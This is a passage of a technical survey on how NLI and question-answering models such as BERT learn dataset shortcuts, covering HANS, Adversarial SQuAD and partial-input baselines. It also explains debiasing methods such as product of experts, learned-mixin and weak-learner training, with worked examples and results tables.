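Utama and colleagues planted a cue in MNLI and tracked BERT's accuracy as it trained. They added a digit to the hypothesis in 30% of the training examples, with 0 standing for contradiction, 1 for entailment and 2 for neutral. The digit matched the label in 90%, 80%, 70% or 60% of these examples, depending on the run. They tested BERT on the same sentence pairs with the digit always right (the "biased" version) and always wrong (the "anti-biased" version).

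In all four settings, BERT's accuracy rose to about 100% on the biased version and fell to almost 0% on the anti-biased one within the first 10,000 training steps. The pattern was clearest when the digit was most reliable.

The run with a proportion of 0.6 is perhaps the most telling, because the digit was right on only 60% of the examples that contained it. BERT eventually gets about 84% of ordinary MNLI right from the sentences. It therefore learned to use the less accurate of the two first, presumably because a single digit is so easy to read. If so, a subtler cue such as word overlap may take longer to learn.

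### Three heuristics in HANS

HANS tests whether models trained on MNLI have learned any of three rules, which McCoy and colleagues call heuristics:

- *Lexical overlap*: a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. The rule fails on "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors".
- *Subsequence*: a premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words. It fails on "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
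- *Constituent*: a premise entails any complete grammatical phrase within it. It fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

Every constituent is a subsequence, and every subsequence is a case of lexical overlap, so McCoy and colleagues excluded subsequences from the lexical overlap category and constituents from the subsequence category. For each heuristic, they wrote five templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it fails, then generated 1,000 examples from each template. The vocabulary lets any noun be the subject of any verb, so a model can't reject a hypothesis just because it sounds odd.

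Models can learn these rules from MNLI because more of its training examples support them than contradict them. The table shows the counts for each rule, along with BERT's original HANS results. HANS merges neutral and contradiction into "not entailed", so chance is 50%.

| Heuristic | MNLI examples for | MNLI examples against | BERT correct, entailed (%) | BERT correct, not entailed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
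| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 95 | 16 |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 99 | 4 |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 98 | 16 |

By these counts, the lexical overlap rule is right on 89% of the MNLI examples to which it applies, much like the cue in the logistic example. In 133 of the 261 counterexamples, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". These are weak evidence against the rule, because a model can fit them by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first.

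BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test set, which did not reveal the problem. On HANS, it correctly rejected 39% of non-entailed pairs like the premise "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" with the hypothesis "The actor saw the doctor", but none of those that swap subject and object. Three older models, trained only on MNLI, did even worse on the lexical overlap items, getting only 1% or 2% of the non-entailed ones right.

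People also find HANS harder than MNLI, and some of their errors come from sentences that are easy to misread. Crowdworkers got 76% right and linguists 97%. But the crowdworkers did about equally well on entailed items (75%) and non-entailed ones (77%), so they don't seem to have followed the heuristics.

The failure comes largely from the training data, because BERT can learn to do the task. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples built like those in HANS to the MNLI training set, BERT got nearly everything in HANS right. However, these examples sometimes created a new cue. In one run, the researchers left out the entailed passives, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists", which entails "The tourists supported the authors", but kept the non-entailed ones. BERT then got 0% of the entailed passives right, probably because it had learned that a passive premise means no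 entailment.

HANS scores also vary a lot between training runs. In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) trained BERT on MNLI six times. Its accuracy on the non-entailed items averaged 27%, with a standard deviation of six percentage points. TinyBERT, a much smaller model, got 0.4% of these items right but 99.8% of the entailed ones, so it almost always followed the overlap rule.

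### Distracting sentences in SQuAD

In question answering, the cue is word overlap, which predicts where the answer is rather than a label from a fixed set. The sentence that shares the most words with the question usually contains the answer, so a system can do well by finding that sentence and picking out a name or date of the right type. Jia and Liang built Adversarial SQuAD to test whether systems do more than this.

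Generating each distracting sentence takes four steps. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", a program first changes key words, turning "ABC" into "NBC" and "domestic" into "foreign". It then picks a fake answer of roughly the same type as the real one, in this case "Central Park". Next, it combines the altered question and fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Finally, crowdworkers correct the grammar and discard any sentence that conflicts with the true answer.

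Jia and Liang tried up to five such sentences per question and kept whichever made the system's answer worst. Across sixteen published systems, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. Keeping the worst of several results exaggerates the drop, since even people make a mistake occasionally. With one sentence chosen at random, the systems still averaged only 46.6%, while people's scores fell from 92.6% to 89.2%.

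Unlike HANS, this test does not depend on skewed label counts. SQuAD passages rarely contain a second sentence that closely matches the question but doesn't answer it, so training includes few examples in which matching words leads to the wrong answer.

### What pretraining changes

BERT did better on HANS than models without pretraining, and later pretrained models did better still. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) found that this is because pretrained models learn more from the few counterexamples in MNLI. Another possible explanation is that pretraining teaches a model enough about language to handle patterns missing from MNLI.

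The study compared BERT with RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but was pretrained on about ten times as much text. Each score is an average over five runs.

| Model | MNLI (%) | HANS (%) | QQP (%) | PAWS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
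| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

Tu and colleagues counted 727 non-entailed pairs in MNLI whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise. This is more than McCoy and colleagues' 261, but less than 0.2% of the training set. To test how much such pairs matter, they removed non-entailed examples, starting with those with the highest word overlap. HANS accuracy fell steadily, and once the removals reached 6.4%, most pretrained models were near chance, no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of examples at random made no difference. So pretraining did not enable the models to handle a pattern absent from the fine-tuning data.

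Training time also mattered. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples levelled off after about three passes through the data, but its HANS accuracy kept rising until around the tenth. The loss on high-overlap counterexamples took more than 15 passes to approach zero. In the logistic example, too, the model fits the counterexamples last. The common practice of stopping training when the ordinary validation score levels off therefore ends training too early for the model to fit the counterexamples.

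PAWS scores barely improved with pretraining, although QQP has 247 comparable counterexamples. Tu and colleagues suggest that PAWS sentences are harder. They average 20.7 words, against 9.2 for HANS, and a reader has to notice a small change of word order in a complex sentence. When trained directly on examples from the two sets, the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS, even with nearly 12,000 examples. A few hundred counterexamples can therefore be enough to correct a model's reliance on one cue but far too few for another.

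These results come from BERT and RoBERTa. Current language models are far larger, and people often use them with a prompt alone, without fine-tuning on a dataset like MNLI. Still, *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that planted cues also affected Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, and that larger size did not ensure robustness.

### A cue in the data that the model may not use

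A classifier that sees only the hypothesis gets about 70% of SNLI right. This doesn't show that a model trained on full SNLI examples ignores the premise, because that model may have learned to use both sentences.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this with RoBERTa, which scored 91% on SNLI with the premise and 70% without it. They selected the test items most likely to contain cues, which were those that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had answered correctly. They then rewrote only the premise of each item so that the correct label changed. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts the original premise, in which she walks the ox through a green field. In the new premise, the ox carries her across the Sahara, which entails the hypothesis.

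A model that used only the hypothesis would repeat its old answer and get these items wrong. RoBERTa got about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI items right, while a word-counting model that saw both sentences got 16%. On 300 items from a related task, in which a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely, RoBERTa scored about 75%.

The results support Srikanth and Rudinger's conclusion that the model uses the premise, but the premise did not always determine its answer. RoBERTa correctly classified 90% of the items whose label changed from contradiction to entailment, but only 42% of those whose label changed from neutral to entailment. There were just 50 items of each kind, so the 42% is imprecise, though it is clearly lower than the rest. Neutral hypotheses often add a detail that the original premise didn't mention, and RoBERTa may have kept treating such details as a sign of "neutral"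 after the new premise confirmed them.

A model can therefore use the premise and still give a cue too much weight, so the result is also compatible with HANS, which tests a different cue. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) notes that writing such edits by hand limits the scale of the test. It also finds that models given the full input may still rely on part of it, depending on the task and the dataset. A more direct test changes only the cue and checks whether the answer changes. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) does this with AI judges that look for the error in another system's work.

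### A partial-input baseline that finds nothing

A low score from a partial-input baseline doesn't prove that a dataset is free of cues either. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, show this with a version of SNLI that gives away every label. They add one code word to the premise (A, C or E) and another to the hypothesis (B, D or F), and each pair of code words stands for a label:

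| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in premise** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **C in premise** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| **E in premise** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each row and each column contains every label once, so neither code word predicts the label by itself. Baselines given only one sentence can't detect the code, but a model given both can reach 100% accuracy without understanding either.

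To look for something similar in the real SNLI, Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only BERT one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, so it solved 15% of the items that the hypothesis-only version got wrong. In one of these, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added noun is "camera". The correct label is contradiction, and similar training examples describe children smiling at a camera.

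Feng and colleagues regard the extra noun as useless to a human reader and the gain as evidence of a hidden cue. That seems right for "camera", which gives no definite information about whether a boy is crying. But in another of their examples, the noun is "train", from a premise about a little boy playing with his toy train, and the hypothesis is that a boy is playing with toys. That noun gives some information about the scene, so part of the 15% may come from the model using the premise properly.

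## Training against a biased model with product of experts and learned-mixin

In standard training, a model learns a cue because using it lowers the loss on most examples. Product of experts removes most of this incentive by combining each of the main model's predictions during training with that of a biased model that uses only the cue. Because the biased model already supplies the cue's information, the main model can lower the loss only slightly by learning it too.

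*Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer) and *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) proposed this as a debiasing method at about the same time. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) trained the two models together. All three papers designed the biased model to capture a cue that was already known.

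### The two stages

In the first stage, researchers train the biased model $b$ on the ordinary training set with cross-entropy, but restrict its input. To capture cues such as "not", $b$ can be a classifier given only the hypothesis. To capture word overlap, Clark and colleagues used a linear classifier with five features, including whether every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. They then kept $b$ fixed during later training.

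In the second stage, the main model reads the full input and produces probabilities $p$. Training minimizes the cross-entropy of the product $\hat p = \mathrm{softmax}(\log p + \log b)$, updating only the main model. At test time, predictions use $p$ alone.

He et al. describe the method as fitting the main model to the residual, meaning whatever the biased model leaves unexplained. They add the two models' logits, which is equivalent to product of experts because the softmax of the sum equals the renormalised product of the models' probabilities.

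The main model still sees the cue. He et al. considered deleting cue words from the data but rejected the idea, because removing a word such as "not" can change a sentence's meaning.

### The loss on one example

Suppose a hypothesis contains "not", and the biased model gives contradiction a probability of 90%. The main model is early in training and does not yet strongly favor any label.

| | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
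|---|---|---|---|
| Biased model $b$ | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Main model $p$ | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| $p \times b$ | 0.3600 | 0.0175 | 0.0125 |
| Renormalised, $\hat p$ | 0.923 | 0.045 | 0.032 |

If contradiction is correct, the loss is 0.08, compared with 0.92 under standard training, which uses $p$ alone. If entailment is correct, the example is a counterexample to the cue, and the loss rises from 1.05 to 3.10.

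The gradient changes in the same way. For the main model's logit $z_k$,

$$\frac{\partial(-\log \hat p_y)}{\partial z_k} = \hat p_k - \mathbf{1}[k=y],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[k=y]$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. Standard training has $p_k$ in place of $\hat p_k$. When contradiction is correct, the gradient on its logit shrinks from 0.60 to 0.08 in size. When entailment is correct, the gradient on the entailment logit grows from 0.65 to 0.96. Under standard training the two cases pull about equally hard, whereas here the counterexample pulls twelve times as hard.

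Expanding the loss shows where the pressure against the cue comes from:

$$-\log \hat p_y = -\log p_y \;-\; \log b_y \;+\; \log \sum_k p_k b_k.$$

The first term is the standard loss. The second is constant because $b$ is frozen. The third grows as the main model puts more probability on the labels the biased model favors, so it penalizes agreement between the two. The sum inside the third term is 0.39 in the example and would be 0.815 if $p$ equaled $b$.

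When $b$ is uniform, $\hat p$ equals $p$, and the example counts as it would in standard training. When $b$ gives the correct label a probability of 1, the gradient is zero and the main model learns nothing from the example. To test the effect across a whole dataset, He and colleagues added a word to SNLI hypotheses. The word revealed the correct label in a chosen fraction of the training examples and was random in the rest. When it revealed the label in 90% of examples, standard training lost about 20 points of accuracy on test data where the word was random, while product of experts with a hypothesis-only biased model lost at most about five. If every training example reveals its label, however, the biased model is always right and the main model learns nothing.

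### What the main model learns from many examples

Suppose 90% of hypotheses with "not" are contradictions, and nothing else in these examples helps predict the label. A main model trained in the standard way learns to predict contradiction with 90% confidence. In the product, $b$ already assigns contradiction 90% probability, so the main model minimizes the average loss by giving all three labels equal probability. Anything it learned about "not" would raise that loss.

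The earlier logistic example, with a cue that is right 90% of the time and a weak feature that is always right, behaves similarly. Standard training needed about 250 steps before the weak feature outweighed the cue. With a frozen biased model that gives the cued label 90% probability, the first step leaves the cue's weight unchanged and raises the other feature's weight by 0.036. From then on the main model, used alone, is right on every example, though at first by a tiny margin. The cue's weight then drifts below zero, so the cue counts slightly against its usual label. This happens because the main model can lower the loss further by cancelling some of the biased model's mistakes.

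### The derivation from Bayes' rule

Multiplying the probabilities has a justification in probability theory. Split the input $x$ into the cue $x^c$ and everything else, $x^r$. Bayes' rule, with $x^r$ held fixed, gives

$$P(y \mid x^c, x^r) \;\propto\; P(y \mid x^r)\,P(x^c \mid y, x^r).$$

Now assume that the cue and the rest are *conditionally independent* given the label: for anyone who knows the label, the rest of the example carries no further information about the cue. Then $P(x^c \mid y, x^r) = P(x^c \mid y)$, and a second use of Bayes' rule gives

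$$P(y \mid x) \;\propto\; P(y \mid x^r)\,\frac{P(y \mid x^c)}{P(y)}.$$

The biased model approximates $P(y \mid x^c)$, and training pushes the product towards $P(y \mid x)$. If the labels are equally common, $P(y)$ is a constant, and the main model has to supply the remaining factor, $P(y \mid x^r)$, which is the prediction from everything except the cue. Researchers usually can't train a model to make this prediction directly, since they have no version of the input with only the cue removed.

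When some labels are more common than others, the plain product trains the main model to predict $P(y \mid x^r)/P(y)$, which ignores how common each label is. Clark and colleagues still left $P(y)$ out of the product because MNLI's labels are balanced and, in visual question answering, they wanted the main model to ignore how common an answer is. In their follow-up, *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, they made $P(y)$ a separate third factor so that it enters the ensemble exactly once.

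Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, put the result in a form that makes its weak point clear. The loss is lowest when

$$p \;\propto\; \frac{P(y \mid x)}{b},$$

whatever $b$ happens to be. The main model therefore learns the intended rule only if $b$ is accurate *as a probability*. Take the hypotheses with "not" again, 90% of them contradictions and nothing else to go on. If $b$ gives contradiction 99%, the best main model gives it only 4% and has learned the cue in reverse. If $b$ gives it 60%, the best main model gives it 75% and keeps much of the cue.

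Xiong and colleagues found that the usual biased model for word overlap was overconfident. Between the two existing stages, they added a calibration stage that adjusts $b$'s probabilities to match how often each label occurs. On FEVER-Symmetric, the better of two calibration methods raised the accuracy of product of experts from 62.0% to 65.9%, compared with 56.5% for standard training. On HANS it raised accuracy from 68.1% to 70.7%, although the uncalibrated scores had a standard deviation of 3.4 points over five runs. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI also recovered from 82.8% to 84.1%, close to the 84.2% from standard training. The formula explains this recovery because, with two labels, dividing by $b$ overturns the best in-distribution answer exactly when $b$ is more confident of that answer than the data warrant. An overconfident $b$ therefore lowers ordinary accuracy more.

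### A planted cue that breaks the independence assumption

Conditional independence is a strong assumption. For instance, a worker who contradicts a caption by inserting "not" probably copies most of its other words, so negation and word overlap would tend to occur together among contradictions.

Clark and colleagues tested how much this matters by adding three kinds of cue to MNLI. Each cue is a digit at the start of the hypothesis. The biased model receives only that digit, while the main model, a recurrent network, receives the full input, including the digit.

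- *Indicator*: the digit matches the label on 80% of the training examples.
- *Excluder*: the digit matches the label on only 3% of them, so it usually rules out one label.
- *Dependent*: 80% of the hypotheses end in "0", and there the first digit matches the label 90% of the time. The other 20% end in "1", and there the first digit is random.

The final digit in the Dependent data shows whether the first digit reliably predicts the label, but the biased model doesn't receive the final digit as input. The first digit matches the label in about 79% of the training set, so $b$ gives the cued label a probability of roughly 79% on every example, which is far too high when the hypothesis ends in "1". The main model does receive the final digit, and it lowers the loss by offsetting the biased model's contribution. If the two digits were its only inputs, the ideal correction would be to give the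 cued label a probability of about 6% on these examples.

At test time the main model runs without the biased model but still corrects for it. On examples ending in "1", where the first digit is uninformative, the main model should predict the cued label 33% of the time on average. Clark and colleagues measured 22.5%. That is closer to 33% than 6% would be, presumably because the sentences themselves are enough to determine the label in many examples.

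For hypotheses ending in "0", the same arithmetic has the opposite effect. Because 79% is too low, training pushes the main model to keep part of the cue.

### Learned-mixin

Learned-mixin multiplies $\log b$ by a weight $g(x)$, so that the main model can turn the biased model up or down for each example. Clark and colleagues compute the weight as

$$g(x) = \mathrm{softplus}(w\cdot h) = \log\!\big(1+e^{\,w\cdot h}\big).$$

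Here $h$ is the main model's last hidden layer for the example, and $w$ is a vector learned along with the main model's other parameters. Softplus keeps $g$ positive, because a negative weight would reverse the biased model's ranking of the classes. With $b = (0.90, 0.05, 0.05)$, a weight of 0.5 softens the biased model's contribution to about $(0.68, 0.16, 0.16)$, and a weight of 2 sharpens it to about $(0.994, 0.003, 0.003)$.

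On the Dependent data, $g$ was 0.00 where the first digit was random and averaged 1.91 where it was informative. On the random-digit examples, the main model therefore no longer had to cancel $b$'s prediction, and it gave the cued label a probability of 34.5%, close to the ideal 33%. A weight above 1 makes sense on the informative examples because $b$ gives the cued label a probability of only 79%, while the digit is right 90% of the time.

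The table gives accuracy on test data with random digits and, in brackets, on test data where the digits relate to the labels as they did in training. A large gap between the two means the model still relies on the digit. The last row is for a model trained with random digits, whose accuracy is the upper limit for debiasing.

| Training | Indicator (%) | Excluder (%) | Dependent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
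| Standard | 69.4 (86.5) | 68.1 (83.6) | 63.2 (87.9) |
| Product of experts | 76.3 (81.3) | 77.3 (80.4) | 71.9 (85.0) |
| Learned-mixin | 76.3 (81.4) | 77.8 (78.9) | 75.8 (77.7) |
| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 76.8 (77.7) | 77.9 (78.6) | 75.8 (76.7) |
| Random digits in training | 78.9 (78.9) | 78.9 (78.9) | 78.9 (78.9) |

On the first two datasets, the plain product works nearly as well as learned-mixin. The Excluder data also show an advantage of combining whole distributions over giving less weight to examples that the biased model gets right. The Excluder biased model assigns the correct label a probability of about 50% on nearly every example, so the weights are almost equal, and the reweighting baseline reached only 70.4%. On the Dependent data, the product leaves a gap of 13 points between the two test sets, and learned-mixin reduces it to two.

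### The collapse of the weight and the entropy penalty

Learned-mixin has its own failure mode. The main model can still learn the cue and set $g(x)$ to zero on every example, which removes the biased model from the product and leaves the standard loss. The training objective does not prevent this, and it happens on some datasets.

To counter it, Clark and colleagues added a penalty to the loss:

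$$R = \lambda\, H\big(\mathrm{softmax}(g(x)\log b)\big), \qquad H(q) = -\sum_k q_k \log q_k.$$

The entropy $H$ measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $b = (0.90, 0.05, 0.05)$, the entropy is 1.10 at $g=0$, 0.39 at $g=1$ and 0.04 at $g=2$, so the penalty pushes $g$ up. Where $b$ is uniform, the entropy is the same for every $g$, so the penalty has no effect.

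The penalty pushes $g$ up wherever the biased model has a preference, including examples where that preference is wrong, so $\lambda$ must be neither too small nor too large. Clark and colleagues used values from 0.005 on planted cues to 2.0 on Adversarial SQuAD. They chose these values by performance on the challenge sets themselves, which they acknowledge as a caveat to the results.

### Gains on the challenge sets

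Besides HANS and Adversarial SQuAD, Clark and colleagues used two datasets deliberately built so that answers differ between training and test. One is VQA-CP ("changing priors"), which rearranges an existing visual question answering (VQA) dataset, where a system answers questions about images, so that the common answers change. For questions that begin "What sport", the most common answer is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in test. The biased model sees only the question's type, which is one of 65.

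They built the other dataset, TriviaQA-CP, from trivia questions paired with passages that contain the answers. In one version, the training set has no questions about places and the test set has only those. A second version is split the same way for questions about people. A model trained on the first version can learn that the answer is never a place. The biased model is given only the output of a program that marks names of people, places and organisations in the passage.

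For Adversarial SQuAD, the biased model scores each sentence in the passage by the words it shares with the question, giving more weight to rare words. The table shows accuracy for HANS and VQA-CP, F1 for Adversarial SQuAD, and the share of answers that match exactly for TriviaQA-CP. The main model for HANS is BERT.

| Training | HANS | VQA-CP | Adversarial SQuAD | TriviaQA-CP, places | TriviaQA-CP, people |
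|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.4 | 39.2 | 42.5 | 41.2 | 39.7 |
| Product of experts | 67.9 | 39.9 | 47.2 | 44.4 | 40.6 |
| Learned-mixin | 64.0 | 48.7 | 42.3 | 41.2 | 41.3 |
| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 66.2 | 52.1 | 51.8 | 47.8 | 44.4 |

The plain product improves every score, though by less than a point on VQA-CP. Learned-mixin without the penalty does not improve scores on Adversarial SQuAD or on questions about places, because the weight collapsed in both cases, averaging 0.13 on Adversarial SQuAD and 0.25 on the place questions. The penalty raised the average to about 5 on each. With the penalty, learned-mixin scores best on every test except HANS.

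#### HANS

The methods differ greatly on HANS in a way that the average scores don't show. The next table gives accuracy on entailed items, then on non-entailed items, averaged over eight runs.

| Training | Lexical overlap (%) | Subsequence (%) | Constituent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96 / 49 | 100 / 8 | 99 / 22 |
| Product of experts | 54 / 81 | 69 / 63 | 71 / 69 |
| Learned-mixin | 96 / 55 | 100 / 8 | 99 / 26 |
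| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 92 / 65 | 98 / 13 | 98 / 30 |

Product of experts made BERT reject entailment far more often, including in many cases where the entailment was true. On the lexical overlap items, this lowered average accuracy over the two columns from 73% to 68%, so the overall gain on HANS comes entirely from the other two heuristics. An overconfident biased model would produce this pattern, and Xiong and colleagues found overconfidence in a biased model with the same features. Learned-mixin kept BERT's accuracy on entailed items but did little to reduce its reliance on the subsequence heuristic.

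Other groups got similar averages. In *Mind the Trade-off* (2020), product of experts gained seven points on HANS and lost 1.6 on MNLI, while learned-mixin raised HANS accuracy from 61.1% to 64.9% with no loss on MNLI. Xiong and colleagues measured 68.1% on HANS for product of experts and 65.5% for learned-mixin, against 61.2% for standard training. In *Mind the Trade-off*, learned-mixin gained only half a point on a version of FEVER-Symmetric and lost three points on ordinary FEVER data.

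#### VQA-CP

The largest gain in the first table, 13 points on VQA-CP, is also the hardest to interpret. Teney and colleagues point out in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) that answers common for a question type in VQA-CP's training set tend to be rare in its test set, and vice versa. They wrote a program that ignores the image and picks answers at random, favouring those that were rare in training. It got 83% of the yes/no questions and 49% of the number questions right, more than any published method they compared it with.

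In their breakdown by question type, learned-mixin scored 73% on yes/no questions, compared with 43% for a standard model of the same type. On questions with other kinds of answers, where inverting the answer frequencies helps little, it scored 45.6%, compared with 44.0% for the standard model. Adding the entropy penalty raised accuracy on number questions from 15% to 31%, but raised it by only 1.4 points on the other answers. When retrained on the original VQA data, the model scored 56.4% with the penalty and 63.3% without it. Most of the improvement on VQA-CP is therefore not evidence that the model uses the image more.

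The weight $g$ was still generally higher where the biased model was more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.77 across the test questions. For questions that begin "Is this a", the biased model's top answer is "no". The weight was 4.65 for "Is this a black bear?" and 0.00 for "Is this a photo or painting?", which "no" can't answer.

#### Adversarial SQuAD and TriviaQA-CP

The Adversarial SQuAD score of 51.8 depends on how closely the biased model fits the test. Clark and colleagues tried two versions of the biased model. One matches all words, and the other ignores pronouns and numbers because the distracting sentences never repeat those from the question. With the version that matches all words, learned-mixin with the penalty scored 48.3 and product of experts 44.4. The penalty also lowered F1 on ordinary SQuAD, from 80.6 to 75.9 with the higher-scoring version.

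Debiasing lowered scores on ordinary questions the least on TriviaQA-CP. Product of experts and plain learned-mixin matched or slightly beat standard training on these questions, and learned-mixin with the penalty lost 1.5 points or less. The gains were smaller for people than for places, perhaps because the main model has trouble telling people from organisations and so never learned a strong rule against answering with a person.

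Some loss of in-distribution accuracy is expected, because the cues help on that data. Clark and colleagues add that the main model effectively trains on less data, because examples the biased model already gets right contribute almost no gradient, as in the worked example. They would have preferred a method that makes the main model solve these examples in some other way, but the product lets it leave them unsolved.

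### Training both models together

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues drop the separate first stage and train both models at once, with the biased model attached to the main model as an extra branch. The branch learns from its own cross-entropy loss, and the main model learns from the loss of the product. If the two share an encoder, the part of the network that turns a sentence into a vector, the branch's loss must not update it, or the encoder would learn the cue. After training, they remove the branch.

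On HANS, this raised BERT's accuracy from 61.9% to 66.3% over four runs. The two-stage version did about as well, so the advantage is mainly convenience. On FEVER-Symmetric, with a branch that is given only the claim, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 66.3% with no loss on ordinary FEVER data. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) repeated the FEVER experiment with five runs and got a smaller gain, from 56.0% to 61.9%.

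The method can handle several cues by multiplying in one biased model for each, so the combined logits are $\log p + \log b_1 + \log b_2 + \dots$. By the argument from Bayes' rule, this is exact only if the cues are also independent of one another given the label. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tried it on MNLI with two biased models, one that takes the hypothesis as input and one that takes word-overlap features.

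| Biased models in the product | MNLI hard subset (%) | HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6 | 61.9 |
| Hypothesis only | 79.2 | 60.4 |
| Word overlap | 77.9 | 66.3 |
| Both | 78.6 | 68.0 |

Each biased model helps mainly with its own cue, and the hypothesis-only model does little to improve accuracy on HANS. In *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias*, training against a hypothesis-only model similarly raised accuracy on the hard subset from 75.6% to 79.8%, but on HANS only from 61.0% to 62.2%. Ordinary MNLI accuracy fell from 84.3% to 76.9%, a much larger drop than in Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' experiments.

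In He and colleagues' experiments, however, a hypothesis-only biased model helped BERT on HANS, though less than an overlap-based one overall. For non-entailed subsequence items, F1 rose from 0.4 to 23.7 with the hypothesis-only model and to 41.2 with the overlap-based one, and the constituent items showed a similar gap. The hypothesis-only model helped more only on the lexical overlap items. Chance may account for part of the disagreement with the other two groups of results. In Mendelson and Belinkov's five standard training runs of BERT, accuracy on non-entailed lexical overlap items averaged 39% with a standard deviation of 19 points.

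### What remains in the main model

Product of experts changes the main model's answers without erasing the cue from its internal representations. Mendelson and Belinkov trained a linear classifier to tell, from BERT's internal vector for a sentence pair, whether all the hypothesis's words occur in the premise. The classifier was right 88.8% of the time when BERT had standard training on MNLI, and 91.7% of the time when BERT was trained jointly with an overlap-based biased model. A measure of how easily a classifier can extract the information also rose. BERT's accuracy on non-entailed lexical overlap items was 39% after standard training and 65% after joint training.

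The loss may be one reason. A main model that can recognise the cue can also correct for the biased model's errors, as it did on the Dependent data, so the loss doesn't push it to discard the information. Mendelson and Belinkov don't think this is necessarily bad, since a model needs to represent negation, for example, to understand a negated sentence.

### A biased model that knows too much

The main model learns to avoid whatever the biased model has learned, even when it is useful. He et al. used a biased model that adds up the word vectors of each sentence and so ignores word order. It scores 66.1% on MNLI, partly by using valid information about word meaning. BERT trained against it lost only 2.4 points on ordinary MNLI. An older model that compares individual words and also ignores word order fell from 72.2% to 56.3%, because the biased model had already learned most of what the older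 model could learn.

A researcher who can name the cue can guard against this by limiting the biased model's inputs to that cue. This isn't possible without a named cue. When Clark and colleagues trained a smaller model alone on the full input, froze it and used it as $b$, the main model always did poorly and sometimes scored close to chance.

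## Obtaining the biased model without naming the bias

When researchers can't name the cue, they have to give the biased model the full input and limit how much it can learn, by using a very small network, a very small training sample or only the lower layers of the main model. These methods all depend on cues being easier to learn than the task, as the digits planted in MNLI were.

### A model with four million parameters

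Sanh and colleagues obtain the biased model by limiting the network's size. They fine-tune TinyBERT, a pretrained model with two layers and 4 million parameters, on the whole MNLI training set for three epochs (passes through the data) with ordinary cross-entropy. They then freeze TinyBERT and train BERT-base (110 million parameters) with it in a product of experts. They don't choose features for TinyBERT or hide part of its input. TinyBERT reaches 67% accuracy on MNLI, compared with 84% for BERT-base.

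They call the small model a *weak learner*. As in the earlier example, the main model learns most from examples that the biased model gets confidently wrong, and it keeps learning from them even after its own predictions are correct. In a task with two labels, suppose the main model gives the correct label a probability of 99.3% and the weak learner gives it 0.7%. Combining the two predictions gives 50%, so the gradient on the main model's logit has a magnitude of 0.5, compared with 0.007 under standard training.

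Sanh and colleagues sorted by hand 1,000 MNLI training examples that TinyBERT had got wrong with high confidence. TinyBERT had predicted contradiction for 46% of them, and in most of those (43% of the 1,000) the hypothesis contained a negation word. It had predicted entailment for 51%, and in most of those (also 43% of the 1,000) the two sentences had at least five words in common. In one pair, the premise is a question about what explains the "stunning logical inconsistencies" in a book, and the hypothesis is that nothing can explain them. The label is entailment, but TinyBERT predicted contradiction. In another pair, the premise is that conservatives concede that a safety net may be necessary, and the hypothesis is that Democrats concede it. The label is neutral, but TinyBERT predicted entailment.

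TinyBERT therefore picked up the two best-known cues in MNLI without any hint about either. Although the method doesn't require knowing the cues in advance, the check looked for cues from the literature, and five shared words are not unusual in a pair of long sentences. Sanh and colleagues also noticed that words like "dull" and "boring" seemed to go with contradiction predictions, but didn't pursue this. Training a weak learner doesn't identify the cues it uses, so someone has to read its errors to discover them. *UNMASK* instead produces a readable rule for each cue.

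Not every confident error is a counterexample to a cue. Sanh and colleagues also tracked TinyBERT's confidence in the correct label during training. For most of the confident errors, this confidence stayed low throughout, and earlier work had found many wrong labels among such examples. Product of experts also gives a large gradient to any mislabeled examples among the confident errors.

### Results with the weak learner

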